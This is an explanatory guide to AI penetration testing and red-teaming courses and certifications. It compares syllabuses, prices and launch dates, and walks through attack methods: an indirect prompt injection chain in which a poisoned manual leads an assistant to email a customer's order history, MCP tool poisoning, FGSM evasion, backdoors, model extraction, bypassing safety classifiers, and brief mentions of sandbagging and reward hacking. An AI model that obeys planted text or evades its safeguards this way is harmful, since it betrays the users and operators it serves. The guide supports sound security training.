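# Training Courses and Certifications for AI Penetration Testing and Red Teaming

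## What the training is for and who offers it

An AI penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into or misuse a system that contains artificial intelligence, ending in a report of the weaknesses found. Companies have paid for penetration tests of their networks and websites for decades. AI penetration testing developed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and businesses began to build large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text, into their products. Since 2023, security training companies, AI companies and volunteer communities have created courses, practice systems and exams for people who want to do this work, though most of the exams date from 2026.

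### What a tester does

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model. The shop has given the model standing instructions to be polite, discuss only orders and returns, and never reveal another customer's details. When a customer asks a question, the software searches documents such as the returns policy, product manuals and past correspondence, adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, and passes on the model's answer. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant can also send emails, such as return confirmations. A model that can call tools like this and take several steps towards a goal is an agent. The connection to the email system may use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to outside tools and data.

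The tester first agrees with the shop on what is in scope and for how long. During reconnaissance, the tester then finds out which model runs behind the chat window, what it can look up, and which tools it can use. GIAC, the certification body tied to the large security training company SANS Institute, counts "model fingerprinting" among an AI penetration tester's skills. This means working out from the outside which model a system runs on.

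Next, the tester tries prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The tester can do this directly, by posing as a customer and typing the text into the chat, or indirectly, by planting it in something the model will read later, such as an email to the support address or a supplier's manual that ends up in the document store. A customer may then unknowingly set off the indirect attack by asking an ordinary question.

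Injection works because the shop's model receives the rules, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as one run of text, and nothing in its construction guarantees that it will treat only the rules as orders. A conventional program, by contrast, can keep commands and data in separate channels. SANS Institute's *SEC536*, the outline of a course on penetration testing AI systems, says the boundary between instructions and data "was never designed to exist in a language model".

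The harm an injection can do depends on what the assistant can access. If the document store holds every customer's correspondence and the email tool accepts any address, one planted document could lead the assistant to fetch another customer's order history and email it out. The tester demonstrates the attack with dummy records and writes up the entry point, the steps, the damage and the fix. Much of the fix is ordinary engineering. The shop can limit searches to the logged-in customer's records and emails to the address on file, neither of which relies on the model to detect the injection.

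The software around the model needs testing too. A badly built interface might let one customer open another's chat by changing a number in a request. An attacker might also run up the shop's bill by making the model do excessive work, which is called denial-of-wallet. If the shop also used an image model to approve refunds from photographs of broken chairs, testing it would involve adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models through their inputs, training data or outputs. Evasion means altering a photograph so that the model misjudges it. Poisoning means corrupting the examples from which the model learns, and extraction means copying a model by sending it many queries and collecting the answers.

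AI red teaming is broader than penetration testing because it covers adversarial testing for harmful or unsafe output as well as for security flaws. A red teamer might try to get the furniture assistant to recommend a dangerous mixture of cleaning chemicals, or check whether it treats customers with foreign names worse. A penetration test with a narrow security scope could leave out both, since neither involves a break-in. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming*, the training company's sales page for its exam, uses the term in the broad sense, with red teamers looking for harmful, biased or illegal content as well as leaked trade secrets.

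Course titles don't reliably show whether a course teaches penetration testing or red teaming. To pass the exam for "Advanced AI Red Teaming", from the security training company OffSec, candidates must compromise a simulated company's systems, which is effectively a penetration test. A SANS Institute course with "penetration testing" in its title also includes labs on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. The term "offensive AI" is even less clear, since it can mean attacks on AI or attacks that people carry out with AI's help. SANS sells a course on each, SEC535 on AI as an attacker's tool and SEC536 on AI as the target.

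### Certifications, certificates and badges

A certification is a credential that an organisation awards for passing an assessment against a stated standard. The assessment may be a set of questions or a practical exam, in which the candidate attacks live systems. Learners practise for practical exams in labs, which are deliberately vulnerable systems that they may attack legally. A lab or exam machine often hides a flag, a secret string that the learner submits to prove that the attack worked. Serious exams are usually also proctored, meaning that someone supervises candidates in person or by camera and screen sharing.

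ISC2, the nonprofit membership body behind the CISSP security credential, is developing an AI security certification and describing the process publicly. *Members at the Center of Building Our AI Security Certification* (2026) sets out three phases. Practitioners define the tasks and knowledge that the job requires, and volunteers write and review exam questions to match. Candidates then sit a pilot exam so that ISC2 can check whether the questions measure the right abilities, and the certification goes ahead only if the pilot succeeds.

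A certificate of completion records only that someone finished a course. ISC2 also issues these. Its six on-demand AI courses take about 16 hours in total and lead to a badge and continuing education credits, with no exam, according to *What ISC2's New AI Exam Guidance Means for Your CISSP Prep*, a guide from the exam-preparation company Training Camp.

A badge is a digital emblem, usually with a link to the issuer's record, that can show either that someone attended a course or that they passed an exam. ISC2 gives one for attending its 16 hours of training. OffSec uses the online service Accredible to issue certificates to people who have passed a supervised 24-hour practical exam. Recruiters have to follow the links to tell whether an emblem represents attendance or a passed exam.

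Some sellers blur the line between certifications and certificates of completion. Infosec4TC advertises a "certification upon completion" for its *AI Security Engineer Workshop*, a series of 12 live sessions, but this is a certificate of completion. OffSec's completion letter falls in between. OffSec says learners who skip its exam can request the letter if they have submitted correct solutions to 80% of the lab exercises in each topic. The letter is decent evidence of work done, but not of what the learner can do under supervision.

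### How the market grew

The trade started with contests and short classes. Learn Prompting, known for its online guides to writing prompts, organised HackAPrompt, a public competition to trick language models into ignoring their instructions. It says more than 3,300 people took part, and the research paper on the contest won a prize at EMNLP 2023, an academic conference on language processing. The company then began selling a six-week live course and an exam, the AI Red Teaming Associate certification (AIRTA+). The exam's sales text describes the state of AI "in 2024", which makes it one of the earliest paid credentials in the field. Security conferences, which have long sold classes alongside their talks, also offered training. Informa Connect, part of the events company behind the Black Hat conference, offers on-demand training by the creator of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for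 automating attacks on generative AI.

Hack The Box (2025), a larger company known for its hacking labs, launched an "AI Red Teamer" learning path with Google on 27 January 2025. Only the first modules were ready at launch, and the company promised the rest over the following months. The path had no exam until 14 months later.

Then, in under eight weeks of early 2026, four credentials reached the market. The first was the Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) from EC-Council, the company behind the Certified Ethical Hacker credential. EC-Council has given two launch dates for it. EC-Council (2026), a press release issued in Berlin on 10 February, said the company had "today launched" a suite of AI certifications that included COASP. The product page, *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, gives the programme's launch date as 15 March, under a banner that in late November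 was still inviting people to register early. EC-Council probably announced the programme in February and started the course in March. It also bills COASP as the first AI security certification built specifically for AI red teamers, which is doubtful because Learn Prompting's exam is older.

CompTIA, a large issuer of general IT certifications, announced SecAI+ on 17 February in *Where AI and cybersecurity converge* (2026). *CompTIA launches SecAI+ to tackle AI security skills* (Williams, 2026) describes a credential for people who secure AI systems and who use AI in everyday security work. Unlike the other exams, it is not mainly about attacking AI. OffSec's AI-300 course followed on 31 March. Two days later, Hack The Box announced the exam its path had lacked, the Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE), in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026). The path had 12 modules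 by then.

Some courses went on sale before their certification exams were available. OffSec's first exam date was 15 July, three and a half months after AI-300 went on sale, so at the start of December 2026 nobody had held the resulting certification, OSAI+, for five months. The gap is longer at SANS. GIAC had promised four AI-focused certifications by the end of 2026, tied to SANS courses on subjects such as offensive AI and the security of language-model applications, but SEC536 was not among the courses it named. SANS first ran SEC536 as a beta, according to the rival training company Practical DevSecOps, and now sells it as a three-day class with 15 labs. The matching exam, the GIAC AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT), is in presale and available only to people who buy an affiliated course. General sale begins on 9 February 2027.

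ISC2 has no AI certification yet. *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (ISC2, 2026) opened the project on 15 July, with a pilot exam expected by the end of the year. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* reported the same plan but gave early 2027 for beta testing. The earlier date has held so far. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2 surveyed 10,000 volunteers about the work and then, on 26 October, began looking for 3,000 people to sit a beta exam in December. If the beta goes well, the full exam will open in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps in January. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, told Poireault that the certification does not have a name yet.

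ISC2 already asks about AI in its existing exams. Its *Q and A Advancing AI Security Together* (2026) says those questions ensure that every certified professional has some competence with AI, while the new credential would recognise deeper specialism. The pilot covers six areas, including governance, data privacy, secure architecture and incident response. Testing shares one area with threats and lifecycle management, so an employer couldn't tell from even a very successful ISC2 exam whether the holder could break into the furniture shop's assistant. Candidates will need four years of relevant paid work, including two in cybersecurity, though an active CISSP can satisfy the whole requirement.

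Credentials for attacking AI systems are only one part of the AI security certification market. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) groups credentials by whether a person defends AI systems, attacks them, automates work with them or governs them, and most of those it lists are for the roles other than attacking. One of these, from the professional association ISACA, is open only to managers who already hold a senior security certification.

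The table sets out the credentials discussed here, with prices where the providers list them.

| Provider | Credential | Launch | Intended learner | Price (US dollars, where listed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Prompting | AIRTA+ | Sales text refers to 2024 | Security and AI safety staff, product managers, developers | – |
| EC-Council | COASP | Announced 10 February 2026; programme start 15 March 2026 | Penetration testers, defenders and AI engineers | From $1,699 on demand, $2,499 live online, $3,299 in person (November 2026) |
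| CompTIA | SecAI+ | 17 February 2026 | Security practitioners; three to four years in IT recommended | – |
| OffSec's *AI-300* | OSAI+ | Course 31 March 2026; first exam 15 July 2026 | Experienced penetration testers, red teamers and security engineers | From $1,749 with the course (June 2026) |
| Hack The Box | COAE | Learning path 27 January 2025; exam 2 April 2026 | Penetration testers, AI engineers, developers | Exam voucher comes with the Silver Annual subscription |
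| GIAC, with SANS Institute | GAIPT | In presale; general sale 9 February 2027 | Penetration testers, data scientists, technical leaders | With an affiliated course only; most GIAC practitioner exams cost $999 (August 2026) |
| ISC2, as reported by Poireault | No name yet | Beta December 2026; planned for early 2027 | Security or AI staff with four years' experience | – |

### How the providers earn their money

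Nearly all public information about these courses comes from the companies that sell them, so it helps to know what each company sells.

For OffSec, EC-Council and SANS, the course is the main product, with the exam attached. OffSec bundles the two and charges bundle customers extra for more 30-day blocks of lab time and further exam attempts. EC-Council also sells through partners, where the same credential can cost more. Fast Lane charges $2,199 for a year of e-learning for the *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*, while EC-Council's own on-demand study starts at $1,699, although the packages may differ.

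Providers can earn money from exams as well as from teaching. GIAC charges $999 for a standard attempt, $899 for a retake, $399 for a practice exam and $175 for a missed appointment. A candidate who buys one practice exam, fails and passes on the second try has spent $2,297 before paying for any teaching. Renewal costs another $499. GIAC, like any provider that sells retakes, earns more from candidates who fail and buy a retake than from those who pass the first time.

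Hack The Box sells its training mainly by subscription. Its Silver Annual plan includes both the learning path and the exam voucher, so the company has a reason to keep adding material and subscribers have a reason to stay. Learn Prompting sells the live course, the exam and a subscription to its other classes, and it advertises a job board for people who pass. HackAPrompt brings in potential customers and has produced a large dataset of malicious prompts useful to anyone who builds defences.

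For some contributors, teaching is a form of promotion. Google and Hack The Box produced a curriculum aligned with Google's Secure AI Framework, so everyone who finishes it has studied security partly in Google's terms. The creator of PyRIT, a Microsoft tool, introduces students to it in a conference class. This doesn't make the teaching bad, and PyRIT is free and also taught by EC-Council. But learners should expect courses to spend a good deal of time on the sponsor's framework.

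ISC2, a nonprofit with more than 265,000 members and associates, offers its own courses and added an AI Security Academy on 16 November (ISC2, 2026). Its members are also potential customers for other training providers, because they must report continuing education credits, which are hours of approved learning that keep a credential valid. SANS's SEC536 course, for example, carries 18 credits. Someone with a CISSP may therefore buy an AI course just for the credits.

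Learners often don't pay for the training themselves. Hack The Box, OffSec and SANS offer companies team plans or group purchasing, and Indiana University covers the cost of the instructor and materials for staff, faculty and students who take its SecAI+ class. This helps explain why so much of the sales copy addresses managers and focuses on skills gaps and business risk.

A seller's page is a reasonable source for its own prices and dates, since customers would quickly complain about mistakes, but its comparisons with competitors deserve less trust. Practical DevSecOps sells a certification called CAISP for $1,099 and also publishes reviews of competing certifications. It lists the same prices as GIAC for a GIAC exam ($999) and renewal ($499). However, its review of OffSec says learners need 50 to 100 hours of prior study to be ready for AI-300, "on top of the course itself", while OffSec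 gives 50 to 100 hours as the length of the course.

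## What the published syllabuses cover

Providers publish syllabuses to attract buyers, so a listed topic is probably taught, but perhaps only briefly. Four syllabuses are detailed enough to compare: OffSec's AI-300, Hack The Box's *AI Red Teamer* path, SANS Institute's SEC536 and EC-Council's COASP. All four cover prompt injection, agents, and the servers and interfaces around a model. They differ most on adversarial machine learning, which takes up more than a third of the Hack The Box path but has no module of its own in AI-300.

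### Four syllabuses compared

The providers divide their syllabuses into different units and describe them in different levels of detail. OffSec lists 11 modules with a sentence or two on each, while Hack The Box divides 12 modules into 230 short sections. SANS has three sections with 15 labs in total, and EC-Council has 10 modules with several learning points each. The table therefore records only where a topic comes up and doesn't measure how much teaching it gets.

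An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so that software can find text with similar meanings. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The supply chain is everything a company takes from others to build its AI system, such as datasets, ready-made models and software libraries.

| Topic | OffSec AI-300 | Hack The Box AI Red Teamer | SANS Institute SEC536 | EC-Council COASP |
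|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Within the modules on agents and RAG | One module, 12 sections, including jailbreaks | Much of section 1; jailbreaks in section 2 | Module 4, including jailbreaks |
| RAG | One module, plus one on embeddings | No module; indirect injection comes under prompt injection | RAG and memory poisoning in section 1 | RAG poisoning among the lab techniques |
| Agents and MCP | Three modules: agents, multi-agent systems, MCP and tools | MCP within the application and system module | Two labs in section 3 | Module 7 on agents; no mention of MCP |
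| Infrastructure and APIs | One module: cloud platforms, model servers, containers | Application and system module, 14 sections | Much of section 2 | Modules 2, 3 and 8 |
| Supply chain | One module | Parts of the data and system modules | Among the stated aims; no lab of that name | Module 8 |
| Adversarial machine learning | No evasion module; tampered datasets under supply chain | Four modules, 88 sections, on poisoning and evasion | One computer vision lab; two labs on model theft | Modules 5 and 6 |
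| Privacy attacks | Recovering data from embeddings | One module, 21 sections | Recovering system prompts and documents | Part of module 5 |
| Defence | No module | One module, 21 sections, plus privacy defences | Alongside each attack | Modules 9 and 10, and part of most others |
| Reporting | No module | No module | No lab | Part of module 9 |

AI-300 is the closest of the four to a traditional simulated break-in at a company. Learners look for AI systems on a network without alerting its defenders, attack agents and the tools attached to them, then move on to cloud platforms and model servers. One module covers systems in which several agents exchange messages, where an attacker might impersonate one agent to another. The last module is a full exercise against a simulated company. *COASP vs OSAI+ (AI-300) The Complete 2026 Guide to AI Security Certifications*, by the training reseller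 Securium Academy, places adversarial machine learning in modules 8 and 9. OffSec's own descriptions of those modules don't mention it, so anyone who wants to study it may want to ask before paying.

Hack The Box starts with much more basic material. The first 49 of its path's 230 sections teach how machine learning works and how to build models such as a spam filter and a malware classifier. Another 88 sections cover poisoning and evasion, 21 cover privacy, and 12 cover prompt injection. A further 14 cover what goes wrong when software uses a model's output without checking it, but most of the path is about models rather than the applications around them.

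SANS Institute covers language-model applications in the most detail. It explains jailbreaks in terms of probability. A model generates text one fragment at a time, favouring likely continuations, and safety training makes refusal a likely response to a harmful request. A jailbreak changes the surrounding text until refusal is no longer the most likely continuation. Its SEC536 course treats safety training as a weak security control because it makes harmful responses less likely but doesn't block them.

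Other parts of SEC536 need no new theory. In one lab, learners get web code into a chatbot's output. If the shop stores the transcript and displays it carelessly, the code runs in the browser of the employee who opens it later. Web testers have known this flaw for decades as stored cross-site scripting. The same section also covers sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could, and reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what its developers intended. Both topics are closer to AI red teaming in the broad sense than to penetration testing.

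EC-Council's COASP has the longest syllabus. The five-day course covers incident response and forensics, attacks on image, audio and text classifiers, and 27 named tools, which leaves very little time for each tool.

All four syllabuses include surprisingly little about reporting, given that testers have to write a report at the end of the job. The providers may assume that experienced testers already know how. But findings about language models need extra care because, as OffSec's *Cybersecurity training in the age of AI* points out, the same input does not always produce the same output. A useful report would therefore state how many attempts the tester made and how many worked, since one screenshot proves only that the attack worked once.

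Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a position paper written mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, that many AI weaknesses have no known fix. They want test reports to recommend layers of protection around the model and to treat each such weakness as a class, with each working attack as an instance of it. Testers trained on websites, where a small code change often fixes the flaw, may not be in the habit of doing this.

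### From a poisoned manual to a stolen order history

Most of the language-model topics in the table relate to indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to this attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no right to direct the agent, but its text can still do so.

Suppose the source in the furniture shop is a bookcase manual, and an attacker has taken over the supplier's email account. In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where information or control passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and so should be checked. Five trust boundaries fail in turn in this attack.

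1. The attacker adds a paragraph to the manual that addresses the assistant instead of the customer, and an employee uploads the file to the document store. The boundary that fails here separates outside authors from the shop's own reference material. The employee recognises the supplier's name and doesn't look for instructions in the text.

2. The software cuts the manual into passages and stores an embedding of each. Later a customer asks how to fix a bookcase to a wall. The software converts the question into an embedding too, and fetches the passages closest to it. The attacker has written the planted paragraph around wall fixings, so it comes back with the rest. The missing boundary is between relevant text and trustworthy text, since the search compares meanings and takes no account of who wrote them.

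3. The software adds the planted paragraph to the model's input, next to the shop's rules and the customer's question, and the boundary between data and instructions fails. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of RAG security, describes this as polluted data turning into control of the system's logic.

4. The model follows the planted text and outputs a request to look up the customer's past orders. In the usual design, which *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) sets out, the model emits a structured tool call, the surrounding software runs it, and the result goes into the model's next input. The boundary that fails is one of authority. The shop gave the assistant access to orders so that it could help customers, and the attacker is now using that access.

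5. With the order history in its input, the model outputs a second tool call, an email to the attacker's address. The software checks that the call is in the right format and sends the message. Nothing separates what the model proposes from what the shop actually does.

Limiting emails to the address on file would stop this version of the attack, and so would removing the email tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an agent that can't send email can't be hijacked into sending it. Limiting searches to the logged-in customer's records would not stop the attack, because the victim is the logged-in customer. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, focuses on attacks that need a tool the user's own task does not. This attack fits that description, because answering a question about wall fixings doesn't require emailing a stranger.

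A manual is only one possible carrier for an attacker's text. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, lists emails, group chats, local files, web pages, replies from other software and code repositories. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, only a way to place text where the agent will read it. Testers therefore have to list everything the agent reads before they can say where an attacker might get in.

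With MCP, the tool itself can be the carrier. An agent reads a short description of each tool to work out when to use it, and a malicious provider can hide instructions in that description. Researchers call this tool poisoning, and *ClawGuard* (2026) cites two benchmarks that demonstrate it. SEC536 teaches it along with the "rug pull", in which the provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. In the Hack The Box path, vautia's *Attacking AI* covers both legitimate MCP servers with flaws that an attacker exploits and malicious servers that attack whoever connects to them. Antisyphon Training sells a course on MCP alone. Its syllabus includes the confused-deputy attack (the older name for step 4), in which a program uses its authorized powers for the wrong party.

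The attack's success rate depends heavily on the model and the test. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection* cites InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases, in which GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the benchmark worded its attacks in only one style and always placed them in the result of the first tool call. The survey of agent threats cites success rates of 50 to 80% against coding agents. SEC536 promises learners the measured success rate of each jailbreak technique, but such a rate means little without the model, date and set-up. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports indirect injection in real attacks, through hidden web content aimed at AI agents.

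The four courses divide the chain differently. AI-300 has separate modules for retrieval, embeddings, agents and tools, so learners practise the steps one at a time. Hack The Box covers the planted text under prompt injection and the tool call under output attacks. SANS stresses the last step, where "a single injection inherits every capability the agent holds". A tester needs to understand the whole chain, because the shop will want to know where to break it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey on tracing what agents do, treats the problem as tracking whether the malicious text affected a later tool call. To show that it did, the tester has to save the retrieved passages and the tool calls along with the final answer.

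### How the fast gradient sign method fools a classifier

Attacks on image models change pixel values instead of wording. Hack The Box and EC-Council both teach the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the same gradient calculation that trains the model. Ian Goodfellow proposed it in 2014, according to Packt's *Attacking image models*.

During training, developers measure the model's error with a quantity called the loss. The loss is high when the model is confidently wrong and low when it is confidently right. For every weight in the model they calculate a gradient, which tells them how the loss would change if they increased that weight slightly, and they adjust the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates the gradient for every number in the input instead. Then the attacker changes the input to increase the loss:

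x' = x + e × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Here x is the original input and x' is the altered one. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, as +1 or −1. The attacker's budget, e, is the most that any single value in the input may change.

Suppose the shop's refund model used only three pixels, with brightness values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The model multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds the results and subtracts 0.5. A score above zero means "undamaged", so the shop refuses the refund. The photograph scores 0.1, and the chair really is undamaged.

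The attacker wants a lower score. The first and third weights are positive, so those pixels should get darker. The second is negative, so that pixel should get brighter. This is the direction the formula gives, because the correct answer has a positive score and the loss therefore rises as the score falls. With a budget of 0.05, the sums look like this:

| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Contribution to score | Altered value | Contribution to score |
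|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Second | −1 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| Third | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Constant | – | – | −0.50 | – | −0.50 |
| Total score | – | – | 0.10 | – | −0.20 |

The score has dropped by 0.3, and the model now labels the chair as damaged. The drop equals the budget multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3).

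This sum also explains why changes too small to see can fool a model. A small 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels. If the weights average 0.1 in size, changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the score by 0.784, because all the changes push it the same way. Real neural networks aren't linear like this one, but Goodfellow's explanation is that they behave enough like linear models for a single step to work. *FGSM and PGD*, by jeffliulab, calls this the linear hypothesis. *AI Evasion*, a set of Hack The Box modules by PandaSt0rm, gives the example of a handwritten 7 that a model confidently reads as a 2 after a change of less than 1%.

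The later Hack The Box modules vary the constraint on the attacker. Iterative FGSM takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time, which helps when the model is far from linear. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the classification. In the three-pixel example, it would change each pixel in proportion to its weight and reach the boundary after moving a total distance of about 0.027, compared with about 0.087 for the FGSM step. Sparsity attacks change as few inputs as possible. Darkening only the third pixel, from 0.20 to 0.16, lowers the score by 0.12, which is enough to flip the classification. PandaSt0rm argues that limiting the number of changed inputs is the realistic constraint when, for instance, an attacker can alter only a few bits of a file.

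The attacker needs access to the model itself to calculate exact gradients, which testers call white-box access. A customer of the shop can only send in photographs and see the decision, which is black-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can estimate the gradients from many queries, or build a similar model, attack that, and send the shop the result. The second method often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one model to another, even between different designs.

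### Poisoning, membership inference and model extraction

Unlike evasion, poisoning requires some influence over the training data. If the shop retrained its refund model on customers' photographs and their claims about them, fraudsters could submit many pictures of intact chairs as broken ones. This is called label flipping, and it makes the model worse in general. In a backdoor, or trojan, attack, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small green sticker, to photographs with the wrong label. The model learns to approve anything with a green sticker but otherwise behaves normally. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the backdoor, because the test photographs have no stickers.

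Syllabuses use the word "poisoning" for several other attacks. RAG poisoning, as in the bookcase manual example, changes what a model reads when it answers, without changing its training. Memory poisoning does the same through notes that an agent keeps between conversations. The shop could delete the manual in a minute, but it may have to retrain the model to remove a backdoor.

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker has someone's record and tries to find out whether the developers trained the model on it. Models are often more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones, and the attacker uses that difference to infer membership. In *Hack The Box Academy*, a learner's review of the path, 0xhackerfren gives the example of a model trained only on cancer patients, where membership alone would reveal the diagnosis. In the version Hack The Box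 teaches, the attacker trains "shadow" models on known data, records how confident they are about members and non-members, and trains another classifier to tell the two apart. The main defence in the module is differential privacy. Developers limit how much any one person's record can alter the model and add random noise during training, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Model extraction takes only four queries on the three-pixel classifier if the system returns exact scores and accepts any input. An all-black image, (0, 0, 0), returns −0.5, which is the constant. The inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return 1.5, −1.5 and 2.5, and adding 0.5 to each gives the weights 2, −1 and 3. A neural network takes vastly more queries, and a system that returns only "damaged" or "undamaged" reveals less per query. Testers therefore check whether the system limits the rate of queries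 and whether it returns scores that users don't need. An attacker who has copied the model can compute its gradients and use them for FGSM.

SANS also covers other ways to extract hidden instructions, including timing attacks. Some systems reply faster when they have already processed the same opening text, so an attacker can measure the delays to recover the instructions a fragment at a time.

### Attacking AI and attacking with AI

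SANS Institute's SEC535, "Offensive AI", covers the use of AI to attack people, networks and Windows computers. Foster Nethercott wrote it and co-wrote SEC536, "Adversarial AI", whose title is easy to confuse with it. Each course has three days of teaching.

In *SEC535*, according to Nethercott, learners start with reconnaissance against a fictitious company, Meridian Systems, using language models to sort through public information and network scan results. On the second day they write phishing emails, clone voices and make deepfake videos. On the third they write malware with a model's help and get it past security software such as Microsoft Defender. The matching exam is the GIAC Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA), and SANS links each day of the course to the exam's objectives. None of the ten objectives GIAC lists requires candidates to test an organisation's AI system, though one asks them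 to distinguish "between adversarial and offensive AI". By contrast, GIAC's objectives for the SEC536 exam, GAIPT, include agents, MCP servers and the trust relationships between them.

The two courses teach some of the same techniques for different purposes. In SEC535, learners bypass a chatbot's safeguards to get usable malware code. SEC536 learners report the bypass itself to the chatbot's owner as a finding. SEC535 also uses RAG, with a document store that helps testers interpret scan results, while SEC536 teaches learners to attack RAG systems. Buyers who can't tell from a course's title which kind it is can check the lab list. If learners attack employees and ordinary computers in the labs, the course is about attacking with AI, even if its sales text often mentions language models.

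Many penetration testers could use both certificates. But GOAA would be little evidence that someone can test the furniture assistant, and a manager worried about cloned voices on the phone would have little use for GAIPT.

### What OWASP, ATLAS and SAIF mappings mean

Nearly every syllabus claims to follow published frameworks, and three come up most.

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of the ten most serious web application risks, publishes similar lists for language-model applications, machine learning and agents. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is guidance on building AI systems securely. The Hack The Box path follows SAIF in dividing an AI deployment into model, data, application and system.

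OWASP's lists rank risks, ATLAS describes what attackers do, and SAIF is mostly addressed to the people who build and run the systems. All three have categories that cover the planted bookcase manual. OWASP's list for language-model applications classes it as LLM01:2025, prompt injection, and the stolen order history as LLM02:2025, sensitive information disclosure. ATLAS has entries for prompt injection and for crafting content that a system will retrieve. SAIF also includes prompt injection, and it calls the unwanted email a rogue action. In *Prompt Injection Attacks*, vautia gives learners the OWASP and SAIF labels before teaching any attack.

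A shared vocabulary lets a tester label a finding so that the client's engineers can look it up, and lets a buyer search two syllabuses for the same entry. OffSec says company boards have begun to ask about these taxonomies, so the labels are useful in a report even if the engineers never look them up.

But providers do their own mapping, and a label doesn't show how much teaching is behind it. A course that spends ten minutes on LLM01 can carry the same label as one that spends two days on it. EC-Council lists 23 ATLAS techniques for COASP, including active scanning, reverse shells and searching the victim's website, which any general hacking course would also cover. It also cites a 2025 edition of OWASP's machine learning list, while PandaSt0rm labels an entry from that list ML01:2023. EC-Council may have copied the year from the language-model list. If so, the mistake is small, but it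 suggests that nobody outside the company checked the mapping. New editions of the lists will also put other mappings out of date.

OWASP's top-ten lists are also incomplete by design, and SANS advertises its SEC536 course partly on its coverage of threats outside them. A catalogue of attacks does not cover the rest of the job, such as agreeing a scope with the client or deciding when to stop testing.

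### Whether chatbot testers need image attacks

Hack The Box gives evasion 63 sections and prompt injection 12. 0xhackerfren estimates in a review that the three evasion modules take about six days and prompt injection takes one. This emphasis is open to question, since most people who take these courses will probably test the chatbots, assistants and agents that businesses have been adding to their products.

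The main argument against teaching the mathematics is the time it takes. A tester with only a chat window can't calculate gradients, and the usual ways into a language-model application don't require them. Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI, and that flaws in complex AI systems usually come from how the model and the surrounding software fit together. That favours more practice with access controls and tool permissions. The TCM Security course that includes *Indirect Prompt Injection* takes this approach, with lessons on whether one user can retrieve another's support tickets, on leaks from document stores, and on abusing an agent that can act on tickets. The mathematics is also hard for many learners, and some may give up before finishing the path.

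PandaSt0rm defends teaching attacks on simple classifiers first because learners can see and measure exactly why those attacks work. They can then apply the idea to language models, where the attacker also changes only the input. The first evasion module uses a spam filter that treats each word as separate evidence. A spammer can add enough innocent words to outweigh the suspicious ones, and the message still reads the same to a person.

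The analogy is limited because FGSM relies on changing numbers by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words. A prompt injection usually works through its meaning. Someone could understand FGSM perfectly and still not know how to word the planted paragraph in the bookcase manual or where to put it.

A better argument for teaching evasion is that many chatbots have classifiers around them, which work much like spam filters. Some screen prompts for malicious requests, and others screen the model's answers for harmful content. SEC536 teaches learners to work out which layer blocked a request and to get past it by rewording, translating or encoding the request. Some automated jailbreaks also use gradients. COASP includes GCG, which uses the gradients of a model the attacker can download to find strings of characters that make a refusal less likely, in the hope that the strings will also work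 on other models.

Shops, insurers and banks still use image models on photographs and documents, and many newer assistants accept images. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade with little progress on making classifiers robust, so a tester who finds such a weakness will rarely be able to recommend a complete fix.

On balance, a chatbot tester should learn some evasion, but much less than Hack The Box teaches. The 12-section spam-filter module, or something like the single computer vision lab in SEC536, would teach the main idea and give some practice. The other two evasion modules, which total 51 sections, make more sense for people who will test malware detectors, fraud systems or cameras. Their inclusion does fit the path's name, "AI Red Teamer", which isn't limited to chatbots. OffSec's choice also has a drawback, because someone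 who has studied only the topics on the AI-300 syllabus might test the furniture assistant thoroughly but not know where to start with the refund model next to it.

### Depth, quality and learning

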